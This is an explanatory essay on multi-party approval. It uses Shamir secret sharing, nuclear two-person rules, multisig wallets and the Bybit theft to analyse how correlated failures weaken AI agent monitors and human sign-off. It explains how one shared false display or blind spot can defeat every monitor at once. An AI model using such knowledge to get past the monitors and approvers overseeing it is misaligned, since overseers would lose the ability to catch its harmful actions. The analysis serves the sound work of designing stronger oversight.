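# When several approvals fail together: what multisig wallet breaches imply for AI monitoring and human sign-off

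## How multi-party approval works and what it assumes

Multi-party approval requires several approvers to consent before a dangerous or irreversible action, such as releasing a large payment or arming a weapon, can go ahead. An approver may be a person, a cryptographic key, or an AI model. Banks, armed forces and computer administrators have used it for decades. More recently, owners of cryptocurrency have put large sums into multisig wallets, which move funds only when a set number of separate keys have signed. Developers of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) now have other models, and sometimes a person, check the actions an agent proposes before they are carried out.

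In each setting, a mistake or crime that gets past one approver should still have to get past another. This protection depends on the approvers failing independently. If a single event misleads or takes control of all of them, the system receives every approval it requires.

### The threshold rule and its older relatives

The general form of the arrangement is the k-of-n threshold rule, under which at least k of n approvers must consent. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir formalized the rule in *How to Share a Secret*, starting from an older puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet and no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. No two groups can lack the key to the same lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. There are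 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of locks to divide a secret number D, such as the key a company uses to sign cheques. The company picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is D and gives each of n people a different point on the curve. Any k points determine the polynomial and therefore D. Because the calculation runs modulo a prime number, k − 1 points leave every possible value of D equally likely. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the company can lose two pieces and still recover its key, while a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. A dishonest executive with one piece needs two accomplices to forge a cheque.

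This guarantee sets how many pieces a thief must hold, but it does not ensure that three honest executives would notice they were signing the wrong cheque.

Older versions of multi-party approval need no cryptography. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines separation of duties as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For instance, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can assign the conflicting roles to different people in advance, or it can enforce the split at the moment of use, as the two-person rule does. Under that rule, any authorised user may take the first step, but a different authorised user must take the second.

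Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of the two-man rule. A 2013 US Air Force instruction, since replaced by the US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), gave the rule's purpose as preventing anyone alone with a weapon from doing something wrong or unauthorised to it. The layout of American missile silos helps enforce the rule. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a launch takes two keys, which are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time available.

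Much of the reasoning behind such rules is about dishonest insiders. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* says that malicious collusion between two or more authorised people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. NIST's catalogue of security controls, available in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, has organisations consider rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. NIST's *dual authorization* entry also requires that each of the two people be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, and a second person without that ability adds little beyond meeting the required number.

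### One multisig payment, step by step

Safe is a widely used multisig wallet on the Ethereum blockchain. It is a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain itself, and it stores a list of owners and a threshold. A payment from a Safe with five owners and a threshold of three works roughly as follows.

1. One owner enters the recipient and the amount in a web application and signs the proposal. This first signature already counts as one of the three. The application sends the proposal to an online service, which, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain, stores it outside the blockchain.
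2. The other owners open the application. It fetches the stored proposal and displays it as a payment awaiting their approval.
3. Each owner who agrees signs, often with a hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds the key and has its own screen. The key signs a hash, a short code computed from the details of the transaction, which comes out differently if any detail changes. Ledger, a maker of hardware wallets, has later signers confirm the same hash on their own devices.
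4. The service counts the signatures. In the worked example in Ledger's *Multi Signature Flow*, the threshold is two, so owner A's signature achieves nothing until owner B adds a confirmation.
5. Once the signatures are complete, anyone at all may submit the transaction to the blockchain. The contract then runs the checks that the Safe Foundation lists in its documentation. It recomputes the hash, verifies that each signer is a current owner, validates each signature and compares the number of valid approvals with the threshold. If everything passes, the money moves. Otherwise the transaction reverts and the wallet stays as it was.

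The contract's checks are strict but cover only the signatures. It cannot test whether the owners understood the payment. Any human judgement of the payment happens in the first three steps and comes from people looking at screens.

*Multisig SOP*, an operating procedure on the Ethereum notes site, has each signer ask what the transaction does and whether the coordinator confirmed it over a trusted channel. The signer then decodes the raw parameters, simulates the result, computes the hashes with a separate tool and compares them with the hardware wallet's display. Later signers must also verify that the holder of the first key created the proposal willingly. A signer who takes an earlier signature as reassurance, rather than as something to check, partly gives up the second review that the wallet exists to provide.

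Some approvals matter far more than approval of an ordinary payment. Owners can use the same procedure to replace one another or lower the threshold, so three bad signatures can determine who approves everything afterwards. Owners can also enable a module, a separate contract that can then move funds without any owner signatures.

### The same sequence around an AI agent

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes an approval chain for the AI agent in Google's Chrome browser. A planning model reads web pages and chooses the next step, such as putting a T-shirt in a shopping cart. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed step serves the user's stated goal and can approve or veto it. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.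 For purchases, messages and other consequential steps, the agent should also pause and either get the user's permission or let the user finish the job.

The coding agent Codex follows a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works within a restricted area of the computer and must request approval before it crosses the boundary. The request goes to a person or, if the user chooses, to a separate reviewer agent, which decides and gives a rationale. After a denial, the main agent looks for a safer path or asks the user, and OpenAI automatically stops the run after repeated denials. The documentation accurately calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The feature therefore replaces the human approver with a model and doesn't add another approver.

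In outline, an AI agent proposes an action, and a rule determines whether the action needs a check. If it does, one or more monitors (AI models or classifiers that can flag or block another system's actions) inspect it. For some actions, a human also gives or refuses sign-off (recorded consent). The system then runs or blocks the action. AI developers use such checks on their own agents too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) takes as its baseline that a person ordinarily reviews agent-written code before it enters a shared codebase and usually has to approve commands outside an allowed list, and that review quality varies by type of work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for the wider strategy of combining safeguards so that the failure of any one does limited damage.

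Approval chains are also part of AI control, a set of safety measures meant to work even if the monitored model is untrustworthy. Developers who take this approach limit what the agent can do and have other models or people check its actions, rather than relying only on training it to behave well. Safety therefore depends heavily on those checkers.

An agent's approval chain differs from a multisig wallet in whose approval counts and which actions need it. The wallet owner who proposes a payment counts towards the threshold, but an agent's own proposal doesn't count as an approval, so a three-signature wallet and an agent with two mandatory monitors both provide two checks on each proposal. Wallet owners also have to sign every ordinary payment, whereas a person overseeing an agent sees only the actions that a rule sends them. If a Codex user sets the approval policy to "never", the reviewer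 receives no actions to review.

### A veto is n-of-n approval

If any one of an agent's five monitors can block an action, the action runs only when all five approve it. This is the threshold rule with k equal to n, or 5-of-5. Shamir observed that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto, which can paralyse the group. If the majority decides instead, the rule is 3-of-5. In general, a harmful action runs only if k monitors wrongly approve it, and n − k + 1 refusals stop any action, harmful or not.

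| Rule for five approvers | Wrong consents that let a harmful action through | Refusals that stop an action | Result if one event misleads three approvers and the other two object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may approve (1-of-5) | 1 | 5 | The action runs |
| Majority (3-of-5) | 3 | 3 | The action runs |
| Any one may block (5-of-5) | 5 | 1 | The approvers block it |

The rules differ in the last column. A shared cause is an event or component that makes several approvers fail at once. Under majority voting, a shared cause that affects three of the five approvers is enough to let a harmful action through, even if the other two object. Under a veto, a harmful action requires a joint miss, meaning that all five approvers let it through, so one approver unaffected by the shared cause is enough to stop it. A majority system is therefore vulnerable to anything that k approvers have in common,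 while a veto system is vulnerable to whatever all n have in common, such as the screen on which they read the request.

The veto also lets one over-cautious or broken approver hold up harmless work. Shamir proposed choosing k and n so that a sufficiently large majority can take an action and a sufficiently large minority can block it.

A multisig wallet treats a missing signature as a refusal, but a system whose monitors only raise flags treats a missing flag as approval, even if the monitor has crashed. To get the protection of 5-of-5 approval, the system has to hold the action until all five monitors have approved it.

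### Three ways to obtain a bad approval

An attacker may take over an approver by stealing a key, bribing or threatening an executive, or gaining control of the software that runs a monitor. The approval then no longer reflects the approver's own judgment. Separation of duties and Shamir's secret sharing both mainly guard against this.

Someone may instead deceive the approver, who is honest and still controls the key but consents based on false information. *Multisig SOP* warns signers about phishing, faked video and counterfeit interfaces for this reason. According to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, the attackers who stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 compromised the signing interface that all of the wallet's signers used.

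An honest approver may also fail to recognise the harm, perhaps for lack of knowledge or context, even when the information is true and nobody has tampered with anything. NIST's requirement that both people be capable of detecting a wrong procedure is aimed at this problem.

A defence against one of these can make another more likely. Chrome's critic sees only a summary description of each proposed step and none of the raw web content, so a malicious page cannot mislead it directly. Parker concedes that this gives the critic less context, but replies that its job is simpler. That may well be right for online shopping, but the critic would still approve a harmful step if the harm lay in a detail that the description left out.

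The distinction matters most when there are several approvers. Taking over three people usually requires three bribes or three thefts, and each attempt gives someone another chance to raise the alarm, so the Missouri argument about collusion is sensible. But it does not apply to deception, because one false screen can fool everyone who reads it without any of the signers conspiring. It also does not apply to blind spots, which two approvers can share simply because they learned the same things.

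A k-of-n approval scheme assumes that one approver's failure tells you little about whether the next will fail. Suppose a bank learns that its first reviewer approved a fraudulent payment. If the reviewers fail independently, the bank has no reason to lower its estimate of the second reviewer's chance of catching the fraud. But if both reviewers relied on the same forged invoice, the bank should expect that the second approved the payment too.

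Computer scientists have met this problem in replicated systems, which run several copies of a service so that it survives when some of them go wrong. In *Schneider on Security*, Fred Schneider calls it reasonable to assume that one copy's failure is unlikely to affect another when the copies are physically separate and have only narrow connections, because such components tend to fail independently. But an attack that compromises one copy would probably compromise the others if the attacker repeated it. Human signers and AI monitors are seldom exact copies of one another, so their risk of failing together lies between these two cases and depends on what they share.

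## How much protection survives when failures are dependent

Suppose a 3-of-5 rule applies, and each of the five approvers independently has a 1% chance of coming under an attacker's control during a year. The probability that three particular approvers are compromised and the other two are not is 0.01³ × 0.99², slightly less than one in a million. There are ten ways to pick the three, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is about 0.0000098. Adding the far smaller chances that four or all five are compromised brings the total to 0.00000985. An attacker would therefore gain enough approvals about once in 100,000 years.

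When each of n approvers fails independently with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of them fail:

P(at least k fail) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, …, n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j approvers from n. Raising the threshold lowers the risk to about 1 in 20 million under a 4-of-5 rule and 1 in 10 billion under a 5-of-5 rule. These figures come from multiplying the approvers' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the approvers fail independently.

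### Adding a shared cause

Now suppose that all five approvers read requests through the same software, and that an attacker has a 0.1% chance per year of taking it over and deceiving everyone. The attacker succeeds if this happens or, failing that, if three approvers fall separately:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00000985 ≈ 0.00101

The risk is now about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than before. Moving to a 5-of-5 rule removes almost all of the risk from separate failures but leaves the 0.001 risk from the shared software, so the total improves only from 1 in 990 to 1 in 1,000. Without the shared software, the same change would have cut the risk by a factor of nearly 100,000.

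Making each approver more reliable doesn't help much either. If training and stronger locks reduced each person's own risk from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk would still be about 1 in 1,000, whereas halving the chance of a software takeover would halve the total.

The threshold matters again if the shared cause cannot affect every approver. In the last column of the table below, only three of the five approvers use the vulnerable software.

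| Rule | No shared cause | Shared cause reaches all five | Shared cause reaches three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 990 |
| 4-of-5 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 5-of-5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Three deceived approvers are enough to defeat a 3-of-5 rule, but requiring a fourth approval cuts the risk about fiftyfold.

### The beta-factor model

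Engineers make nearly the same calculation for backup pumps and generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out the method in a 1988 guide, *Procedures for Treating Common-Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*. The guide attributes a common-cause failure to a root cause, which can break a component, and a coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to that cause. If two humidity-sensitive devices are in the same room, the humidity is the root cause and the room is the coupling mechanism. The probability that both fail is then greater than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

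Ordinary tests can miss such a coupling. The guide describes a backup safety injection system at a US nuclear plant with identical valves, whose motors were all too small to open them against the pressure of the running pumps. Routine tests did not reveal the fault before the plant needed the valves. A repair can also create a dependence. At the Peach Bottom plant, staff had connected the air-start systems of diesel generators 3 and 4 to that of generator 1 to correct an earlier failure. When generator 1 went out of service for maintenance in June 1977, generators 3 and 4 lost their air supply, and only one of the plant's four generators could still run.

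The beta-factor model, which the guide calls the most widely used model with a single added parameter, divides a component's total failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β comes from common causes and the remaining 1 − β from the component's own faults. The model assumes that a common-cause event disables every component in the group. For a system of three components that fails when any two do, the failure probability is approximately

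3(1 − β)²Q² + βQ

More reliable components shrink the Q² term quickly, but βQ falls only in proportion to Q. In the five-approver example, each approver has a total failure probability of about 1.1%, of which 0.1 percentage points come from the shared software, so β is about 0.09. These shared-software failures account for 99% of the 3-of-5 system's failures.

Adding members cannot reduce the risk below βQ, so a group can be at most 1/β times safer than one of its members. If β is 0.09, the limit is about 11 times. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the expected values under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 are 0.005 to 0.05 for electronics of diverse design, which correspond to limits of 200 and 20 times. The paper applies the same model to AI reviewers and infers a β of about 0.46 from one panel of AI judges, assuming that each judge misses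 10% of errors.

The model's weakness is that it assumes a shared cause always disables everyone. The NRC guide notes that real common-cause events at nuclear plants often spare some components. It describes the model as reasonably accurate for up to three or four components and too pessimistic for larger groups. An alternative in the guide, the binomial failure rate model, allows for this by distinguishing lethal shocks, which disable every component, from nonlethal shocks, which give each component a separate chance of failing.

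Convincing but imperfect phishing messages sent to all five approvers would be a nonlethal shock. If each approver has an independent 30% chance of falling for one, the chance that at least three do is 16%, but the chance that all five do is only 0.24%. A 5-of-5 rule is therefore far safer than a 3-of-5 rule here, even though the same attack reaches everyone.

When one component fails and its twin still works, the NRC doesn't accept a successful test of the twin as proof that the failure was independent. Poor maintenance or another organisational fault may have put both components at risk, even if only one has failed so far. The regulator's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) says that plant operators have often relied on such tests to argue for independence.

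### Two approvers with different miss rates

Approvers can also differ in accuracy and share only some of their errors. An exact formula covers every case for two approvers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses it to study pairs of language models that judge the same claims.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful requests that each approver misses. Record each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two records is 1 only when both approvers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the records is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. A 0-or-1 record with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation. For records of this kind, statisticians call the correlation the phi coefficient, φ, though Gorbett and colleagues write it as ρ.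 Rearranging gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The p₁p₂ term is the rate under independence, and the rest is the extra overlap that correlation adds.

The individual miss rates also limit how large or small the overlap can be. Two approvers cannot both miss a request more often than the more accurate of them misses one. If one misses 60% of requests and the other 70%, they must also miss at least 30% together, because there are not enough requests to keep their misses apart. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

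max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Gorbett and colleagues give the example of one approver that misses 10% and another that misses 5%. Together they miss 0.5% if their errors are independent and at most 5% if they are not, so the joint miss rate can vary tenfold while each approver's accuracy stays the same. The table below uses the formula to calculate values across this range. Its last column gives the conditional catch rate, which here is the share of the more accurate approver's misses that the other catches.

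| φ | Joint miss rate | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

A correlation (φ) of 0.1, which many fields would consider weak, more than doubles the joint miss rate here. At 0.69, the highest value these miss rates allow, the less accurate approver catches nothing that the other has missed. The proportional increase is larger when misses are rarer. For two approvers who each miss 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

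However, Gorbett and colleagues point out that a more diverse checker may also be less accurate, which can outweigh the benefit of lower correlation. Suppose a developer has the pair above with a φ of 0.3, and replaces the approver that misses 5% with one that misses 20% but lowers φ to 0.1. The joint miss rate rises from 2.5% to 3.2%.

### The effective number of approvers

For larger groups, statisticians often convert the average correlation into an effective number of approvers, meaning how many fully independent approvers would carry the same information. The formula comes from the variance of an average. In this formula, k counts all the approvers in the group, not the approvals a rule requires. If each approver's error has variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the average of k errors has variance v[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. The average of m independent errors has variance v/m. Setting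 the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a φ of 0.3, five approvers are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 2.7. Adding more never raises the number above 1/φ, or 3.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges and found them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Random variation in their individual judgments still averages out, so the panel's scores become steadier but stay nearly as biased as one member's. An observer could easily mistake that steadiness for accuracy. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown, for information sources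 in general, that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

The effective number measures how much averaging helps, and it can badly understate the risk that everyone fails at once. The five approvers with shared software have a φ of only 0.09, so by this measure they are equivalent to 3.7 independent approvers. Yet all five fail together about once in 1,000 years, while even three independent approvers with the same individual failure rate would all fail only about once in 750,000 years. The shared cause is rare enough that it barely affects the correlation, but it accounts for most of the chance of losing the money.

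### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that supports the belief that more voters make better decisions. It assumes that voters decide independently and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as an odd-sized group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

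The proof treats votes as independent tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be dependent even when voters do not influence one another. A secret ballot prevents influence, but jurors still hear the same witnesses, share concepts and methods, and sit in the same hot room, so they tend to make the same mistakes, like the bank reviewers who relied on the same forged invoice.

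Jurors who do not talk to one another may well err independently once the evidence is fixed, but this does not rescue the theorem. If the witnesses are convincing liars, each juror is probably wrong, and adding jurors makes a wrong majority more likely. A revised theorem in the encyclopedia entry assumes only that jurors do well more often than badly across cases. Larger juries are still more reliable under this assumption, but their accuracy levels off. If the evidence misleads the typical juror in 10% of cases and helps in the rest, accuracy approaches only 90% as the jury grows, because adding jurors does not correct misleading evidence.

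*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives the example of three AI judges that are each wrong 15% of the time and decide by majority. If their errors are independent, the binomial formula puts the majority's error rate at 6.1%. (The review gives 5.7%, which matches the chance that exactly two judges are wrong and omits the case in which all three are.) At a correlation of 0.6, the review's figure rises to 11.4%, and at 1.0 the panel is no better than one judge. The 0.6 is an assumed value for judges from one model family and was not measured on clinical tasks.

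### Hard cases without a shared cause

Approvers can fail together even if they share no software, employer or source of information, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. A request that one careful reviewer misses is likely to be one of the hard ones.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out for NASA the consequences of dependent failures. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee modeled each version as a random draw from all the programs that competent teams might write. They defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. Later authors called this share the input's difficulty.

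Two versions drawn independently both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two average failure rates gives (E[θ])², where θ is the probability of failure on a given input. The true probability that both fail is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is picked at random with equal odds, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25, even though neither affects the other.

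The gap can be much larger. In an example from the review article *Modelling software design diversity*, 99% of inputs never cause a failure. The other 1% consists of four kinds of input, each of which causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on an average of 0.58% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in this example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. When the first program fails, the second has a 64% chance of failing on the same input.

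Differences in difficulty between inputs can matter even when most programs handle each input correctly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrative distributions, no more than 10% of programs fail on any input, and the average failure rate is 1 in 5,000. Five versions deciding by majority would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen.

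Adding more versions can make majority voting less reliable. On an input on which 60% of programs fail, a single program fails 60% of the time and a majority of five fails 68% of the time. If any one of the five could block the result, as in a 5-of-5 approval rule, a failure would get through only 8% of the time. Vetoes are therefore especially useful on hard cases, as long as each approver has some chance of spotting the problem.

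All these results depend on which inputs occur. According to the review article, a program's reliability applies to a particular environment, and tests in one cannot predict it in another. If the hardest of the four rare inputs in the article's example became the only input, two programs would fail together 49% of the time instead of 0.37%. Average miss rates on ordinary requests are therefore a poor guide to how approvers will do against someone who deliberately sends difficult ones.

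Mathematically, a lethal shared cause is the extreme case of difficulty, where θ equals 1. Correlation alone does not reveal which kind of dependence a group has. For example, two groups of five approvers could have different kinds of dependence even if every approver misses 10% of harmful requests and every pair has a φ of 0.5.

- In one group, a false shared source makes everyone miss 5.3% of the requests, and each approver independently misses 5% of the rest.
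- In the other group, 18% of the requests are hard. Each approver independently misses 55% of the hard requests and none of the easy ones.

Both groups have an effective number of 1.7, but all five approvers miss 5.3% of requests in the group with the false source and 0.9% in the group with hard requests. A sixth approver using the same source would not help the first group, but in the second group, a sixth approver of the same kind would catch 45% of what the other five miss.

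### Deliberate diversity

Littlewood and Miller (1989) replied that Eckhardt and Lee had assumed every team draws its program from the same pool. A project manager can instead require different programming languages, tools or testing methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another. Programs written by methods A and B then have separate difficulty functions, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

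In theory, reviewers deliberately trained by different methods can fail together less often than independence would predict, because the covariance between their miss rates can be negative. For reviewers trained by the same method, the corresponding term is a variance, which cannot be negative. Suppose two kinds of invoice fraud are equally common. Reviewers trained by method A miss 10% of forged signatures and 30% of inflated prices, and those trained by method B have the opposite weaknesses, so each reviewer misses 20% overall. Independence would predict that two reviewers jointly miss 4% of the fraudulent invoices. Two A reviewers jointly miss 5%, while an A reviewer and a B reviewer jointly miss only 3%. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reached the same result for physical components that work in varying conditions.

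Whether using different methods helps, and by how much, depends on the voting rule. For systems that fail only if every version fails, which correspond to n-of-n approval, Littlewood and Miller proved that it is best to spread the available methods evenly, other things being equal. For example, five versions built by three methods should follow the pattern AABBC, not AAABC. They found no comparably simple rule for majority voting among three versions. According to the review article, majority voting can be less reliable with three versions built by different methods than with three built by the same method, even if all the methods are equally good on average.

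It is harder to show that two real methods have opposite weaknesses. The review reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in one experiment and a negative correlation in another, where researchers had planted errors in the programs. It calls the negative case contrived. Even that result took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, far more than an ordinary project would commission.

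## Signers who see the same false screen

On 21 February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion because its approvers relied on the same software, as in the five-approver example. Three executives approved a transfer that they had all read in the same web application. Attackers had altered the application, so they did not need to steal a key or forge a signature.

### The Bybit theft

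Bybit held a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a Safe contract that required approval from three owners, according to BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026). Cyfrin, a blockchain security firm, puts the number of owners at six. Bybit routinely moved ether from this wallet to one it used for daily business.

The attackers first tricked their way into the computer of a developer at Safe, the wallet provider. From there they reached the cloud storage that supplies the web application to users' browsers, and they replaced part of the application's code. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, a security firm Bybit hired, dated the altered file to two days before the theft. Sygnia found that the code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one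 other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* reports that other Safe customers loaded the same code but were not targeted. Their payments went through normally, so their experience could not have warned Bybit.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, and two other executives had to sign off on a routine transfer, according to a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Zhou signed last. According to a summary by CertiK, another security firm, he said in a livestream two hours after the theft that the page had shown all the signers the correct destination and that its web address was Safe's.

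When a signer agreed to the transfer, the altered code sent a different transaction to the signer's hardware wallet, then restored the original details after the device had signed. Rivas and colleagues infer from this that the next signer also opened what looked like the planned transfer. They could not confirm this from Safe's stored records because Safe's service no longer returns them for Bybit's wallet.

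The transaction that the three executives actually signed gave the attackers control of the wallet without moving any ether. In a Safe wallet, one contract holds the money and stores the address of a second contract, which contains the rules, including the signature check. The signed transaction replaced that address with the address of a contract the attackers had written, which could empty the wallet without any signatures. BlockSec counts five further transactions, which took about 401,000 ether and smaller amounts of related tokens without needing the executives' approval.

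Half an hour after Zhou signed, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned him to say the ether was gone. The attackers had restored the clean web code two minutes after their transaction ran, but Sygnia still found the altered version on every computer that had started or signed the transaction, because the browsers had kept copies.

The FBI blamed the Bybit theft on hackers backed by the North Korean government. Estimates of the loss range from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. In the first week, some researchers thought Bybit had recovered more than $100 million, but Fortune (2026) reports that the exchange could not recover the stolen funds and restored its reserves with outside financing.

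### Blind signing

A hardware wallet should provide a check on the computer it is connected to, because an altered web page cannot change what the device's own screen shows. Each of Bybit's signers therefore had the correct transaction details available on a Ledger device before signing, and BlockSec says these would have differed from the details on the web page.

However, it was in a form that few people can read. Blind signing means approving a transaction without reading, or being able to read, what it will do. Some hardware wallets show only the transaction's hash, while others can show labelled fields. Rivas and colleagues illustrated how little such fields reveal by putting the original and altered transactions side by side in MetaMask, a browser-based wallet. Both consisted largely of long strings of characters, and the labels did not explain the part that mattered, the instruction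 inside the transaction.

The most important visible difference was one digit in the field for the type of operation. A 0 means the wallet makes an ordinary call to another contract, while a 1 means it runs that contract's code with the power to change the wallet's own records. Even a signer who noticed the 1 could have thought it was legitimate, because Bybit had deliberately made a similar transaction in January. The attackers had also named their function "transfer", which, as CertiK points out, made the instruction resemble a simple token payment.

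Zhou said he had not verified the data on his Ledger before signing. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers in general relied on what the web page displayed. They think companies should plan for this failure because blind signing is so likely.

Comparing the devices with one another would not have revealed the swap, because all three executives signed the same malicious transaction and their devices would have produced the same hash. To find a mismatch, someone would have had to compute the expected hash from the planned transfer, on a machine that did not get its information from Safe's web page, and compare it with the hash from the devices.

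The hardware wallets protected the keys but added very little as a second review of the payment, because a signer who cannot interpret the device's screen has to rely on the web page. For such a signer, the device's conditional catch rate (the share of the web page's errors that it exposes) is close to zero.

### The dispute over responsibility

On the day of the theft, Safe said it was confident that nobody had exploited its official web application. According to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*, a spokesperson argued that an attacker who could do so would have picked a larger target than Bybit. Five days later, Safe confirmed that the attackers had used a developer's computer. On 28 February, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) added that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its web application.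 This is compatible with Sygnia's findings, because the attackers changed the copy of the code that browsers downloaded and did not need a flaw in the original.

In a press release, Bybit (2025) stressed that its investigators had found no sign of a breach in its own infrastructure, and that the attackers had used a Safe developer's credentials to deceive the signers. This also appears to be true. The attackers got the money even though Safe's contracts worked as designed and Bybit's keys were not stolen.

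Critics replied that Bybit's executives had approved something they could not read. Changpeng Zhao, former chief executive of the rival exchange Binance, asked how the attackers had got past the Ledger step when several people had to sign. Hasu, an investor in Safe, argued that a company moving more than $1 billion has no excuse for not verifying the message on a second, offline machine, and that blaming Safe teaches the wrong lesson. The founder of the trading firm Wintermute accused Hasu of distorting the facts, according to ChainCatcher's *Hasu defends Safe amidst controversy*. Cyfrin also considers the signers ultimately responsible, though it acknowledges that Safe's infrastructure failed them.

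Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, told the New York Times that Safe's free tool suited hobbyists better than an exchange holding billions in deposits. Ledger sells a competing storage system to companies, and it also made the devices whose screens were so hard to interpret. Zhou accepted some of the blame, saying he should have paid more attention to this area.

These accounts name different missing checks because the theft depended on a chain of steps, and a check at almost any of them could have stopped it:

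- Safe could have detected that browsers were receiving code its developers had not released.
- Safe's service could have compared each signature with the transaction it was storing. Rivas and colleagues found that it now rejects mismatches, and they believe Safe added this check after the theft.
- Bybit could have recomputed the hash on a separate machine.
- The makers of wallets and devices could have displayed the instruction in plain language.
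- Bybit could have used a wallet that did not permit this type of operation. Trail of Bits lists the setting among the control failures, though it warns that parts of its analysis are extrapolated from outside.

Each party mostly pointed to a check that someone else should have made. They can all be right, because when several checks are missing, any one of them can explain the failure.

The checks would have affected the approvers' independence differently, however. Better protection of Safe's code makes a false page less likely, but one that gets through still deceives every approver. In the five-approver example, such protection lowers the 0.1% chance of a software takeover. Recomputing the hash elsewhere helps even if the takeover succeeds, because it gives at least one approver information that the false page cannot alter.

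### Radiant Capital

Attackers had already used false displays against multisig wallets twice in 2024.

| | WazirX | Radiant Capital | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 July 2024 | 16 October 2024 | 21 February 2025 |
| Approvals required | 4 of 6 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Loss | About $235 million | $50 million to $58 million | $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Source of the false display | Disputed | Malware on the signers' computers | Altered code from the wallet provider |

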